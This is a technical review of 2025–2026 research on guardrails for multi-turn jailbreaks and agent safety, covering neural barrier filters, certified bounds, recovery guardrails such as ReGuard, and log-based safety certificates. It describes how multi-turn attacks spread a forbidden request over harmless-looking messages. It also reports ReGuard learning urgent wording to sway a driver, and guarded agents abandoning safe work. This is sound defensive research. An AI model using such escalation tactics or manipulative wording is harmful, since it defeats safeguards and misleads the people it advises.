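BarrierSteer and BRT-Align work within a single reply, but some harm develops over a whole conversation. A user can spread a forbidden request over several messages that each look harmless. The last one may refer back to earlier answers without naming the subject, which leaves little for a filter to detect if it checks only that message. The model's own replies also become part of the text it continues, so several detailed answers make another one more likely. *MultiBreak* (2026), which collects such conversations for testing models, found that prompts that are harmless alone can become effective attacks in a dialogue.

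The danger of a message depends on the state the conversation has already reached, so a dynamical description suits this problem. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) describes today's content classifiers as coarse approximations of safe sets that lack a mechanism for forward invariance, which would keep a conversation inside the safe set from one turn to the next. A group at Carnegie Mellon University has tried to build such a mechanism.

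### The neural barrier function

Hu, Robey and Liu (2026), in *Steering Dialogue Dynamics for Robustness against Multi-turn Jailbreaking Attacks*, use the conversation turn as their unit of time. At turn k, an existing sentence-embedding network converts the user's query into a vector uₖ and the model's reply into a vector zₖ. Two small networks, f and g, then model the conversation:

xₖ = f(xₖ₋₁, uₖ), zₖ = g(xₖ, uₖ), x₀ = 0

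The hidden state x consists of 768 numbers. Training adjusts both networks until g predicts the embedding of the actual reply, so x has to retain whatever earlier queries contribute to that reply.

The reply is not an input to f, so two conversations with the same queries have the same x, even if one chatbot refused every time and the other gave detailed answers. Hu and colleagues assume that the same queries lead to consistent replies. This assumption makes the method easy to attach to any chatbot without access to the model's internals, but it leaves out part of the state that an attacker exploits.

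A third network predicts how harmful the reply will be before the chatbot writes it. For the training data, GPT-4o rated every reply from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counts as harmful. The safety predictor is

h(xₖ₋₁, uₖ) = P(rating 5) − highest probability among ratings 1 to 4

Positive values of h mean danger, the reverse of the margin functions in earlier sections. If the five probabilities are 10%, 10%, 20%, 25% and 35%, h is +0.10 and the query counts as dangerous, even though the network assigns a 65% probability to a harmless reply. If rating 1 has a probability of 50% and rating 5 has 45%, h is −0.05 and the query counts as safe.

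The *neural barrier function* is the worst case over the queries that a user might plausibly send next:

φₖ(x) = max over plausible queries u of h(x, u) + η

A state belongs to the safe region if φ is negative. The threshold η is zero or more, and raising it shrinks the region.

In a safety analysis, the user's query is the disturbance, as in Bajcsy and Fisac's game, although Hu and colleagues call it the control input. The defender can only block the query, but blocking is powerful because a standard refusal is always available and never counts as harmful. A filter with this option therefore needs a memory of the conversation so far more than a prediction of how it will continue.

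### From the theorem to the filter

The invariance theorem sets two conditions for every turn k:

φₖ(xₖ₋₁) < 0 and max over plausible u of φₖ₊₁( f(xₖ₋₁, u) ) < 0

The left-hand condition means that no plausible query can elicit a harmful reply now, and the right-hand condition means that no plausible query can lead to a state where the next query could elicit one. Hu and colleagues call the model *invariantly safe* if both conditions hold throughout the conversation.

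The proof treats the predicted rating as the real one, so h has to be correct for every plausible query. The conditions also apply only to the states along one sequence of queries and those one step away from it. To cover every conversation, somebody would have to check the conditions in every state that plausible queries can reach, just as the car's barrier condition had to hold in every state of its safe set.

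Nobody can list all plausible queries, so Hu and colleagues add a corollary for use in training. It assumes that each query in a recorded attack is the worst possible one, both for the current turn and as preparation for the next. The maximum then disappears, leaving two conditions that a program can check on recordings:

h(xₖ₋₁, uₖ) < −η and h(xₖ, uₖ₊₁) < −η

The guarantee depends almost entirely on this assumption, which treats the worst result measured as the worst possible. The assumption also fits gradual attacks badly, because the query that best prepares the next turn is seldom the most dangerous one now. In one of the paper's examples, the opening query has an h of about −0.56, far from the boundary. The corollary therefore gives no assurance against an attacker with a new strategy, and Hu and colleagues list the reliance on known strategies among their limitations.

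The deployed filter is simpler than the theorem. It computes h for the query the user sent and blocks the query if h + η ≥ 0. It doesn't search for worse queries or check the following turn. Hu and colleagues liken it to the filters of Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, which rate an action by the worst margin that will follow it, but h mainly predicts the rating of the next reply. One term in the training loss does concern the following turn, but it pushes h below zero in the early turns of recorded attacks. A safety value function would instead rate those turns by the failure that follows. It is not obvious why the term helped, but with η = 0, one of the attacks succeeded against GPT-3.5 Turbo 13.5% of the time when the filter was trained with the term and 38.5% when it was trained without it.

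### Eight models and three attacks

The training conversations came from four automated attack methods, all directed at GPT-3.5 Turbo. Hu and colleagues then put the filter in front of other models and tested it with 200 harmful aims from HarmBench. Each table cell gives the result without the filter, then with it. MTBench rates helpfulness in conversation from 1 to 10, and XSTest contains harmless questions that sound dangerous. The first six rows use η = 0.001.

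| Model | ActorAttack succeeds | Crescendo succeeds | Opposite-day succeeds | MTBench | XSTest refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 58.5% → 4.0% | 56.0% → 23.5% | 78.5% → 37.5% | 8.00 → 7.59 | 7.8% → 7.8% |
| GPT-4o | 60.0% → 3.5% | 56.5% → 26.0% | 72.5% → 32.5% | 9.35 → 8.77 | 0.4% → 2.6% |
| o1 | 51.0% → 9.0% | 44.5% → 28.0% | 53.0% → 21.0% | 9.22 → 8.83 | 3.9% → 5.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20.0% → 4.0% | 21.5% → 12.0% | 9.5% → 4.5% | 9.14 → 8.61 | 5.2% → 7.4% |
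| Llama-3-8B | 42.5% → 4.0% | 45.0% → 18.0% | 40.5% → 15.0% | 7.96 → 7.42 | 7.8% → 9.6% |
| Phi-4 | 40.5% → 1.5% | 38.0% → 15.5% | 33.0% → 12.0% | 8.23 → 7.76 | 8.7% → 10.0% |
| GPT-5 | 35.5% → 4.0% | 35.0% → 15.0% | 32.5% → 10.5% | – | 5.2% → 12.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 54.0% → 11.0% | 37.0% → 30.0% | 25.0% → 13.5% | – | 3.5% → 7.4% |

The filter lowered the success rate of every attack on every model, including models much stronger than the one that supplied its training data. It nearly stopped ActorAttack, but Crescendo still succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 30% of cases.

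The filter also sharply lowers scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, which the conversational scores do not show. GPT-4o's score fell from 87.0% to 62.7%. For each of the five models that Hu and colleagues tested, the filter blocked between 28% and 30% of the questions that the model would have answered correctly. The similar losses make sense because the filter reacts to the question, not the model. Hu and colleagues attribute the losses to general-knowledge questions that arrive without context and are unlike anything in the training data.

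With η = 0, GPT-4o's knowledge score barely falls, to 85.1%, but the filter loses most of its protection. Crescendo then succeeds 48.5% of the time and Opposite-day 64.5%. A small change in η has a large effect because many values of h are close to zero. In the paper's example, a conversation about heist films leads to a request for a robbery plan, for which h is 0.0002. The filter blocks that request, then passes a milder question for which h is −0.0009.

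Hu and colleagues recommend η = 0.0005 as the best balance. They base this on ActorAttack, the easiest of the three attacks to stop, and do not report results for the other two at that setting. Llama-3-8B's MMLU score fell from 66.0% to 60.0% at one setting of η and to 55.8% at another, and the recommended value lies between those two settings.

Fine-tuning the model to refuse the same training attacks has different weaknesses. On Llama-3-8B, it cut ActorAttack's success rate to 7.0% and kept the MMLU score at 63.3%, but Opposite-day still succeeded 44.0% of the time, and the model refused 21.7% of the XSTest questions. Even when trained without ActorAttack and Opposite-day, the barrier limited their success rates to 17.5% and 15.0% on the same model.

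The test against an adaptive attacker is less informative. For each turn of Crescendo, the attack program wrote three versions of its query and sent the one with the *highest* barrier value. The attack's success rate on the defended GPT-3.5 Turbo rose only from 43.0% to 43.5%. But the filter blocks a query when its value is high, so an attacker trying to get past it would choose the version with the lowest value.

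### An independent test

In *TRACE*, Miah, Anika and colleagues (2026) ran the released barrier as one of several baselines for their own defence. They used Llama-3.1-8B, 120 harmful aims and seven attack methods, and set the barrier's threshold to zero.

| Attack | No defence | Neural barrier | TRACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| ActorAttack | 45.0% | 7.5% | 4.2% |
| ICON | 86.7% | 7.5% | 1.7% |
| AMA | 48.3% | 31.7% | 19.2% |
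| Crescendo | 74.2% | 60.0% | 14.2% |
| FITD | 80.8% | 74.2% | 20.0% |
| X-Teaming | 90.8% | 85.8% | 20.8% |
| Chain-of-Attacks | 98.3% | 87.4% | 21.7% |
| Average | 74.9% | 50.6% | 14.5% |

Miah and colleagues call this pattern a generalization gap, meaning that the barrier transfers to some styles of attack but not to others. Whether an attack was in the barrier's training data explains only part of the gap. The data included Crescendo, which mostly got through, but not ICON, which the barrier almost stopped.

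The average of 50.6% understates what the barrier can block, because the threshold of zero is weaker than the 0.001 behind Hu and colleagues' main results. At the same threshold, the two papers' results are quite similar. Crescendo's success rate fell by about a fifth in both, from 45.0% to 36.0% in Hu and colleagues' test on the slightly older Llama-3-8B. A higher threshold would also have prevented more harmless answers. Even at zero, full compliance with harmless but sensitive-sounding prompts fell from 93.0% to 87.5% on average.

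TRACE, which uses no control theory, fine-tunes a model to reread the whole conversation before each reply, list signs of manipulation, and rate how plausible innocent and hostile readings are. The model then answers fully, answers with limits, or declines. During attacks, the model found at least one sign of manipulation in 4% of first turns and 85% of seventh turns, so the evidence builds up over the conversation, as the dynamical picture suggests.

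TRACE had an advantage in this comparison because its training data included five of the seven attacks, but it was still clearly better on FITD and AMA, which were new to both defences. One likely reason is that TRACE uses the full transcript, including the model's replies, while the barrier uses only 768 numbers computed from the queries. However, TRACE generates an average of 521 tokens of reasoning per turn during attacks and 251 in ordinary conversations, while the barrier needs only an embedding and a few small networks.

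### How risk compounds over many turns

All these figures come from particular attacks. A guarantee would have to cover every permitted attack, and even a good guarantee for one turn weakens quickly over many. If the next reply is safe with probability at least 99% after every safe history, then the probability that 50 replies in a row are safe is at least

0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.605

or about 61%. At 95% per turn, the figure is 60% after 10 turns and 8% after 50. A determined user can also start again. Over ten conversations of 50 turns each, the 99% guarantee leaves less than 1%.

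The words "after every safe history" are essential because, if 99% is only the average at each turn, the failures may all fall in different conversations, and up to half of all 50-turn conversations may contain one. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) gives a related example of an agent that attempts a dangerous task in two steps. If one hidden circumstance makes both steps succeed, and it is present 1% of the time, each step will succeed in 1% of tests when tested alone. Multiplying the two rates suggests a success rate of 0.01% for the whole task, but the true rate is 1%.

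They also show that the risk depends on how much progress a failed attempt erases. Suppose a dangerous task has four steps, and an agent fails all ten tests of each step. Under their assumptions, these results give 97.5% confidence that the agent has at most a 1% chance of completing the task within 169 attempts at single steps, if every failure sends it back to the beginning. If the agent keeps its progress, the same bound covers only 10 attempts. A chatbot that refuses one message and then continues the same conversation is closer to the second case, because the attacker keeps the context built up so far.

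### Modes and persistence

Liu, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence*, try to improve on the guarantee that comes from multiplying per-turn probabilities. If p is the lowest probability of a safe next state, over all safe states and all messages the attacker may send, then the conversation stays safe for k turns with probability at least pᵏ. They prove that no method can give a better guarantee without further assumptions, because pᵏ is the exact probability in a system where every turn is an independent draw. They therefore add two kinds of structure.

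The first is a division of conversation states into *modes*, which are clusters of similar embeddings. Within each mode, they estimate the lowest probability that the conversation stays both safe and in that mode. For each possible move between modes, they estimate the lowest probability that the move is safe. Multiplying these numbers along a route through the modes gives a bound for that route, and the guarantee uses the worst route. In their example, p is 0.9, staying within a mode is 98% safe and changing modes is 70% safe. For 20 turns with three changes of mode, the bound is

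0.98¹⁷ × 0.7³ ≈ 0.24, compared with 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12

The improvement depends on the user changing the subject only a few times, which nobody can enforce. If the subject changed at every turn, the product would be 0.7²⁰, or less than 0.1%.

The other assumption is *safety persistence*. The margin is the distance from the current state to the unsafe region. A system is (α, β)-persistent if, from every safe state and for every permitted attacker, there is a probability of at least β that the next state is safe and keeps at least a fraction 1 − α of the margin. The probability of staying safe for k turns is then at least βᵏ. Liu and colleagues present this as an improvement whenever β is greater than p. If β were 0.995, the 50-turn guarantee would rise from 61% to 78%.

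But β cannot be greater than p if both are true worst cases. The persistence condition requires the next state to be safe, so a system that meets it with probability β is safe with at least that probability, and p is at least β. In the experiments on LLaMA-2, β is 0.79 and p is 0.78. Liu and colleagues estimated β from 100 sampled pairs of states and messages per mode, and an average over samples can exceed a worst case. The gain from persistence therefore does not validly tighten the guarantee.

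The paper's final formula combines modes and persistence. It equals the mode formula multiplied by β once for every change of mode, so it can never give a higher bound than the mode formula alone. Yet the paper's combined bounds for LLaMA-2 are slightly higher, at 0.36 compared with 0.34 after five turns. Both figures cannot follow from the same estimates and the published formulas.

### The bounds on six models

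The table compares the reported bounds with simple multiplication, and with the share of test conversations that stayed safe under an escalating attack.

| Model | Bound, 5 turns | Multiplication, 5 turns | Bound, 10 turns | Multiplication, 10 turns | Stayed safe in test, 10 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.55 | 0.44 | 0.32 | 0.20 | 62% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.18 | 58% |
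| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.44 | 0.35 | 0.22 | 0.12 | 49% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.18 | 0.11 | 45% |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.13 | 0.08 | 38% |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 30% |

Even taken at face value, a bound of 0.32 allows more than two thirds of ten-turn attacks on GPT-4o to succeed. For LLaMA-2, the bound after 20 turns is 0.02.

The bounds also cover only an attacker who can change at most five characters in each of a set of reference messages. Gradual attacks work through the meaning of the messages and don't require such changes. Replies were classified as safe or unsafe using a list of refusal phrases and forbidden words, although a neural classifier gave a similar bound for LLaMA-2 (0.33 at five turns, compared with 0.36 using the list). The modes came from 500 safe conversations, so they may not include the states an attacker would steer the conversation into.

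Liu and colleagues point out that observed safety always stayed above the bound, even under an escalating attack that goes beyond five characters. That attack followed fixed templates and did not adapt to the model's replies. In their introduction, they cite adaptive attacks that succeed almost every time within ten turns, which would leave observed safety far below 0.32. The certificate doesn't apply to such attacks, so they don't contradict it. Liu and colleagues say their framework could cover changes of meaning once there is a method for certifying a single turn against such changes.

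## Can a guardrail steer an AI agent back to safety instead of refusing?

A chatbot under attack can refuse to answer, usually without harming anyone. But if an agent steering a car stops responding while the car is heading for an obstacle, the car hits it. Pandya and colleagues used this example in October 2025 to argue that a guardrail for agents has to determine what to do after it detects danger. Most existing guardrails only block the dangerous action, while theirs, called ReGuard (from "recovery guardrail"), replaces it with a safer one. ReGuard is a trained filter of the general kind that two members of the group, Bajcsy and Fisac, had proposed in 2024.

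Refusing an action is safe only if the situation stays safe while the agent does nothing. When the guardrail in *OSGuard* (2026) blocks an action on a computer desktop, the agent gets feedback and proposes another action "from the same state". That works because little changes on a desktop between clicks, but a moving car will have changed position half a second later. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (2025) improves agents' safety by instructing them to quit when they cannot rule out harm from any possible next action, which assumes that quitting is harmless. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a benchmark, also treats halting at once as the right response when an agent discovers midway that continuing would cause harm. Halting makes sense before an email is sent, but less so when it leaves a task half-finished. The survey *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) points out that a robot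 can leave an appliance in a dangerous state even after completing its task.

Blocking also makes agents abandon harmless work. For *AgentGuard* (2026), three reviewers examined 300 runs of a guarded coding agent and found 55 in which the agent gave up work it could have finished safely.

### Failure in the world

The failure labels in BRT-Align and the dialogue barrier came from judging the text. Pandya and colleagues instead define failure by what happens in the world, regardless of how the assistant words its messages. For example, if a shopping assistant must leave its user enough money to live on, the margin function is the user's bank balance minus the monthly cost of living.

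The agent doesn't see the world directly. It receives a description in text, and its latent state z encodes the recent descriptions and actions. Its own output is also text, such as "steer left", which a program or a person turns into a physical action. The safety value is

V(z) = max over actions of min{ g(s₊), average of V(z₊) }

where s₊ is the next state of the world and z₊ the agent's next latent state. Unlike BRT-Align's version, this equation keeps the maximum over actions, so a negative value means that even the best available actions would not prevent failure.

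### One network for the monitor and the recovery

ReGuard is a fine-tuned version of Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model from Meta. A language model normally scores each possible next token by how well it continues the text. ReGuard is trained so that each score instead estimates the safety value after choosing that token. These scores serve as both the monitor and the fallback policy. ReGuard allows the agent's proposed action if its score is positive, and otherwise replaces it with the highest-scoring action.

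The model learns these values by trial and error in a simulator:

1. The simulator describes the situation in words.
2. The model writes an action, one token at a time.
3. A token that marks the end of the action makes the simulator move the world forward one step and report the new margin.
4. The learning algorithm adjusts the scores to fit the discounted safety equation of Fisac and colleagues.

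The discount factor is 0.99 per environment step. There is no discount between tokens, because the margin cannot change while the model is still writing.

A model trained only for safety may start to write gibberish. Developers usually prevent this by penalising departures from the original model's probabilities, but such a penalty would shift the scores, and ReGuard needs zero to remain the boundary between safe and unsafe. Pandya and colleagues instead restrict the choice to the likeliest tokens, which together make up 90% of the original model's probability. When the output is a whole sentence, they also blend the two sets of scores:

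probability of a token ∝ exp( (original score + β × safety value) / T )

with β = 38 and a temperature T of 1. The large β compensates for a difference in scale, since the original scores are around 20 to 30 and the safety values mostly below 1. A token with a safety value 0.1 higher than another's has its relative odds multiplied by e^3.8, or about 45. Only the driver-advice experiment uses this blending. In the driving experiment, the model answers with a single letter.

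### Driving from a text description

The simulated car moves at a constant speed and cannot brake. Every half second, the model chooses between left, right and straight on. The state consists of three numbers, two for the car's position and one for its heading. The simulator turns them into 370 tokens of text that give the distances and angles to the obstacles, the road edges and the goal. This text includes everything that affects the car's future, but few real agents will have such complete information.

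The car could avoid failure forever by driving in circles, so Pandya and colleagues added a margin for the goal. The value is now positive only if the car can reach the goal without a collision. This means the fallback can drive the car to its goal as well as perform an emergency manoeuvre. Each method in the following table steered the car the whole time.

| Method | Reached the goal | Failed |
|---|---|---|
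| Filter that sees the true state | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| Text model rewarded for matching that filter | 81.9% | 16.2% |
| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| Text model rewarded by a language-model judge | 44.4% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o | 31.7% | 68.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 23.4% | 70.2% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 22.8% | 76.8% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 22.3% | 72.5% |

ReGuard reached the goal about 90% as often as the filter with the true state, although it took 66 hours to train instead of one. The general-purpose models did much worse without special training. They date from 2024 and 2025, and GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so the table is weak evidence of how well a current model would drive.

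Some of their scores as monitors also look suspicious. GPT-4o misjudged almost every proposed action, calling safe ones unsafe and unsafe ones safe, so reversing its answers would have made an almost perfect monitor. The problem may lie in how the researchers posed the question or scored the answers.

The comparison between the two reward-trained text models is more informative, because they share a base model and a training algorithm. One was rewarded for choosing the same action as the filter with the true state, the other for choosing an action that a language model rated as safe. Basing the reward on the language model's ratings instead of the filter's correct actions cut the success rate from 81.9% to 44.4%. Copying correct actions also worked slightly better than learning with the safety equation, so the equation apparently isn't the only way to learn a good recovery policy, although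 the filter that supplied those actions had learned them with the same equation.

### Why a one-step monitor warns too late

Pandya and colleagues then applied ReGuard to three Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, so that it intervened only when its monitor flagged a problem. They used the same guardrail for all three models without retraining it. The main baseline was a monitor in the style of LlamaGuard, Meta's safety classifier, which was retrained to predict whether the next action would cause a crash and could respond only by stopping.

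The LlamaGuard-style monitor had the lowest failure rate because stopping ended the simulation just before the crash. The car reached the goal no more often with this monitor than with the unguarded models. ReGuard had the highest success rate with all three models.

Adding a recovery policy to the one-step monitor hardly helped, even when the policy was the one that had succeeded in 81.9% of runs by itself. The geometry of the track explains why. In the units of the text description, the car covers 5 metres per decision and turns in a circle with a radius of 12 metres, while each obstacle has a radius of 10 metres. A car driving straight at the centre of an obstacle must start to turn at least

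√((10 + 12)² − 12²) − 10 ≈ 8.4 metres

before its edge. At 12 metres, a hard turn still works. If the agent drives straight on, the car is 7 metres away and a crash is certain, but a one-step monitor approves the move because the car hasn't touched anything. It approves the next move too, and objects only at 2 metres, when even the best driver could do nothing.

This is the same problem as the braking car at the beginning, and it is where reachability analysis contributes most to ReGuard. The monitor has to identify the point after which its own fallback can no longer restore safety, and training the monitor and fallback together should achieve this.

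The experiment leaves out a useful baseline, a monitor trained to predict whether the unguarded agent will crash at any later time. That monitor would give plenty of warning, but if the agent drove badly, it would raise alarms almost constantly.

### The monitor trusts its fallback too much

ReGuard's monitor approved 99% of the actions after which its fallback could keep the car safe, but it detected only 56% of the actions after which the fallback would fail. Pandya and colleagues conclude that the monitor overestimates the fallback's ability to recover.

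The monitor's overall judgement of which states are safe agreed closely with that of the filter that sees the true state (an F1 score of 0.99, where 1 is perfect). It predicts fairly well which states an excellent driver could still survive, but the fallback driver it relies on is not that good. Bajcsy and Fisac's filter theorem requires the monitor to be right about the actual fallback, so it doesn't apply here. A threshold above zero, like the 0.3 used for the Skittles, would catch more of these errors but also interrupt more safe driving. Pandya and colleagues say they offer no formal guarantee, and suggest adding a statistical one after training.

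The test also used the same two obstacles in the same places throughout, so ReGuard may have learned the layout of this track. Moving the obstacles would be a fairer test of whether it can interpret the description.

### Eight shopping carts

In the shopping experiment, the agent sees the text of a web page and must bring a cart under a $50 budget before checkout. In the published example, the cart holds seven items worth $469.89, and the agent may remove five. Three items cost more than $50 each, so it must remove those three and then choose which two of the four cheaper ones to remove.

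The ordinary Llama-3.1-8B removed four items, three of them cheap, then the most expensive item, and reached checkout with $118.98 in the cart. ReGuard and GPT-4o both finished at $40.94. GPT-4o removed the four most expensive items in order of price, then the cheapest one. A few lines of code that removed the most expensive item at every step would have left $31.46.

There were only eight starting carts. After 150 hours of training, ReGuard succeeded with seven (87.5%), as did GPT-4o. The small model from which ReGuard started succeeded with five.

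The example also does not fit the safety value function as written. A cart worth $469.89 is over budget from the start, so its lowest margin is negative no matter what the agent does later. The experiment counted only the total at checkout, so the agent had to *reach* an acceptable state before a deadline. This is a reasonable way to model many recovery tasks, but it needs a different equation, which resembles the one Pandya and colleagues used for driving toward a goal.

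### Advice to a driver who may not listen

In the last experiment, ReGuard advises a driver, played by Llama-3.1-8B, instead of steering. One version of the driver has no special instructions. The "urgent" version deviates from the advice unless it sounds urgent.

Pandya and colleagues put the correct steering action into ReGuard's prompt, along with the fact that this driver responds only to urgency. The experiment therefore tests whether ReGuard can word the instruction so that the driver follows it, not whether ReGuard can work out what the car should do.

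| Driver | When it gets advice | Adviser | Reached the goal | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Every step | Untrained Llama-3.2-1B | 82.4% | 16.6% |
| Ordinary | Every step | ReGuard | 84.9% | 15.1% |
| Urgent | Every step | Untrained Llama-3.2-1B | 42.9% | 56.7% |
| Urgent | Every step | ReGuard | 53.3% | 46.5% |
| Ordinary | Never | None | 44.9% | 54.7% |
| Ordinary | When the monitor objects | ReGuard | 64.2% | 25.4% |
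| Urgent | Never | None | 26.4% | 67.8% |
| Urgent | When the monitor objects | ReGuard | 41.6% | 57.1% |

For the ordinary driver, almost all of the benefit comes from knowing the correct answer, since the untrained adviser did nearly as well. Training matters more with the urgent driver, but almost half of those runs still failed. The adviser cannot act for the driver, so even a perfect plan helps only if the driver is willing to follow it.

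ReGuard learned to capitalise "RIGHT" and mention the danger of obstacles ahead. The danger was real in this case, but training rewards any wording that influences the driver, whether or not it is true. Bajcsy and Fisac warned about this risk of manipulation.

### Averages and simulators

ReGuard's value equation averages over what may happen next, as Bajcsy and Fisac's did, so it can hide a small chance of disaster. This makes no difference in the driving test, where each action has exactly one result, but customers and websites are less predictable. Pandya and colleagues acknowledge that a latent state may represent several possible worlds and that a robust version would have to keep all of them safe, but they use a single estimate for simplicity.

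One compromise is to learn a probability instead of an average margin, since a 95% chance of success is easier for an operator to interpret. *Temporal Difference Learning of Probabilistic Reach-Avoid Value Functions* (2026) estimates the probability of reaching a goal safely, and a filter switches to a backup policy when this estimate falls below a chosen level. In 100 runs with a simulated hopping robot, the filter produced 6.4% more successes on average, and 7.9% more under disturbances stronger than those in training.

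The need for a simulator is the larger obstacle. ReGuard's driving version took 400,000 training iterations, and nobody can safely train an agent by letting it empty real bank accounts. If the simulator gets the consequences of actions wrong, the guardrail will learn to recover from dangers that don't exist and overlook real ones. Pandya and colleagues name the lack of reliable simulators as an open problem for many kinds of agent. Each guardrail also learns one fixed failure set, so a new safety rule would require new training.

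### Imagined consequences

In 2026, several groups tried to look ahead without an accurate simulator. *SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) has a language model predict the short-term and long-term consequences of each action an agent takes on a computer and compare them with a list of safety rules. In one example, an agent changes the system's version of Python to make a project run, which looks harmless but later breaks other software. If a predicted consequence violates a rule, the agent receives an explanation and revises its plan. SafePred doesn't simulate many steps ahead because Chen, Liao and colleagues consider such simulations unreliable.

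On 44 tasks with long-term risks from the OS-Harm benchmark, the agent broke a rule in three tasks without a guardrail and in none with SafePred. The paper reports a 35.0% task success rate for SafePred on these tasks, but no whole number of successes out of 44 gives that figure. The results for the full benchmark and for the short-term tasks imply that the agent completed 11 tasks (25%) with SafePred, compared with 10 without a guardrail. It completed three with HarmonyGuard, which judges only the current action. Looking ahead therefore seems to have avoided the drop in task success that guardrails usually cause, without making the agent much more capable.

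*SafeMCP* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) is closer to reachability analysis. It defines a state as unsafe if it is a failure or if every available action leads to an unsafe state. A language model predicts the next state and removes tools that could lead to danger from that state. For example, an agent that has to fix a connection may open a single port if it can no longer disable the firewall. SafeMCP needs no recovery policy of its own because the agent looks for another way with the tools that remain.

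The mathematics behind it has two mistakes. First, Wang and colleagues take the largest set that fits their definition when they need the smallest. The set of all states always fits, so every state would count as unsafe. Second, they claim that every state outside the unsafe set has an action with no risk of entering it. Their proof works only if actions have predictable results. If each action has a 10% chance of causing a failure, failure isn't certain, yet no action is free of risk.

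In tests with GPT-4o on 144 tasks, SafeMCP raised the safety score from 0.42 to 0.99, while the share of tasks completed usefully fell from 25% to 22%. Llama Guard 3, a content classifier, barely changed the safety score, at 0.41, because a dangerous tool call may contain no offensive text. *StepGuard* (2026) also found that such classifiers generally struggle with agents' actions over several steps. In SafeMCP's tests, GPT-4o both simulated the tools and judged the results. Human raters agreed with 98% of its safety judgements, but they could not check whether real tools would have behaved like the simulated ones.

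In *DreamGuard*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026) replaced the language model with a much smaller network that updates a summary of the agent's actions in about 25 milliseconds. DreamGuard intervened before the first hazardous step in 96.3% of unsafe long recordings. Its training labels increase as a recorded hazard approaches, so it learns how soon harm tends to follow, not whether the agent could still avoid it. It can pass, hold or block an action but cannot suggest an alternative. The guardrails in *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) give corrective feedback, but if the agent keeps failing, they block the call and alert a person.

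Unlike ReGuard's simulator, none of these replacements measures consequences in the world. Real records of past actions are another possible source of information about consequences, and *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates* (2026) uses them to build a filter with a certified limit on risk.

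## What can be guaranteed when an agent's state is written out explicitly?

An engineer can stop an agent from deleting a company's files without reading the model's hidden states. It is enough to know whether the agent can write to the directory, whether anyone has approved the change, and what a delete command does. In *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates* (October 2026), Ali Baheri and Peng Wei therefore treat the language model as a controller that nobody can analyse, and the software around it as the system whose behaviour they have to predict.

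### A list of facts as the state

The agent's state is a short list of facts, each true or false, such as "holds write permission" or "an irreversible call has executed". An engineer chooses the facts for each application. Four facts give at most 16 states, few enough for an exact calculation. Computer scientists have long checked software this way, a method called model checking. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) gives "authenticated" and "budget exceeded" as examples of facts that matter for agents.

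An action is a type of tool call. One special action, HALT, ends the task and hands control to a person. Baheri and Wei make four assumptions:

1. The current facts and the action determine the probabilities of the next facts, so the rest of the transcript adds nothing.
2. An unsafe state stays unsafe, because nobody can undo the harm.
3. HALT is always available and always safe.
4. The environment responds to an action in the same way whichever model chose it.

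The assumption about HALT suits file systems and payments better than moving cars. If all four hold and the probabilities P are known, the highest possible risk of harm within the next k tool calls is

Vₖ(s) = max over allowed actions a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) · Vₖ₋₁(s′)

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′. V is 1 in an unsafe state and 0 after HALT, so here a high value means danger. The roles have also changed since the braking car, whose controller tried to stay safe while the disturbance worked against it. Here the language model takes the disturbance's place, and the calculation assumes that it always picks the most dangerous action the filter allows. The result therefore holds for a careless model, and for one that has received malicious instructions.

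### From logs to a certificate

P is unknown, so Baheri and Wei use agents' logs to count how often each outcome followed each pair of state and action. An agent's earlier results influence which actions it tries next, so the number of samples for each pair can depend on the outcomes. Baheri and Wei therefore fix a sample size n for each pair before looking at the logs and use only the first n outcomes.

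The true probabilities will differ somewhat from the counted frequencies. With confidence 1 − δ, the absolute differences for each pair add up to no more than

β = √( (2/n) · ln( (2ᵐ − 2) · R / δ ) )

where m is the number of outcomes the pair can have and R the number of pairs with an uncertain outcome. The calculation of V then uses the most dangerous probabilities within this limit, which it finds by moving up to β/2 of probability from the safest outcomes to the most dangerous ones. If a pair has fewer than n samples, the calculation assumes the worst outcome that the engineer has listed as possible.

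The resulting number is an upper bound on the risk for every controller behind the filter, so an operator can replace the language model without repeating the calculation. To build the filter, a program starts with all actions allowed and forbids them one at a time until the bound is within a chosen budget, giving priority to actions that a competent agent seldom uses. Some filter always meets the budget, because one that allows only HALT has no risk.

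*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also covers every controller at once, and Baheri and Wei don't claim to be the first to do so. It proves more than they do, showing that its filter allows all safe policies and only safe ones on a learned model whose probabilities are uncertain. However, it collects its samples from a simulator, while Baheri and Wei's method uses existing logs.

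### A worked example

Suppose an agent has to write a report from a private file and some web searches. The engineer describes its state with three facts: "has read private data", "has network access" and "private data has leaked". The agent fails if the third becomes true. It may read the file, connect, disconnect, search, send email or halt. It can make up to five calls, the risk budget is 5%, and δ is 5%. All the numbers in this example are invented.

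A leak can happen only when the agent has both private data and network access. The logs contain no emails sent in that state and 10,000 searches, 100 of which leaked private data through the search terms. Two pairs are uncertain, each with two possible outcomes, so β is about 0.0296 for searching, and the calculation adds 1.48 percentage points to the observed leak rate of 1%.

| Action, with private data and network access | Leak rate in the logs | Upper bound |
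|---|---|---|
| Search | 1.00% | 2.48% |
| Email | No data | 100% |

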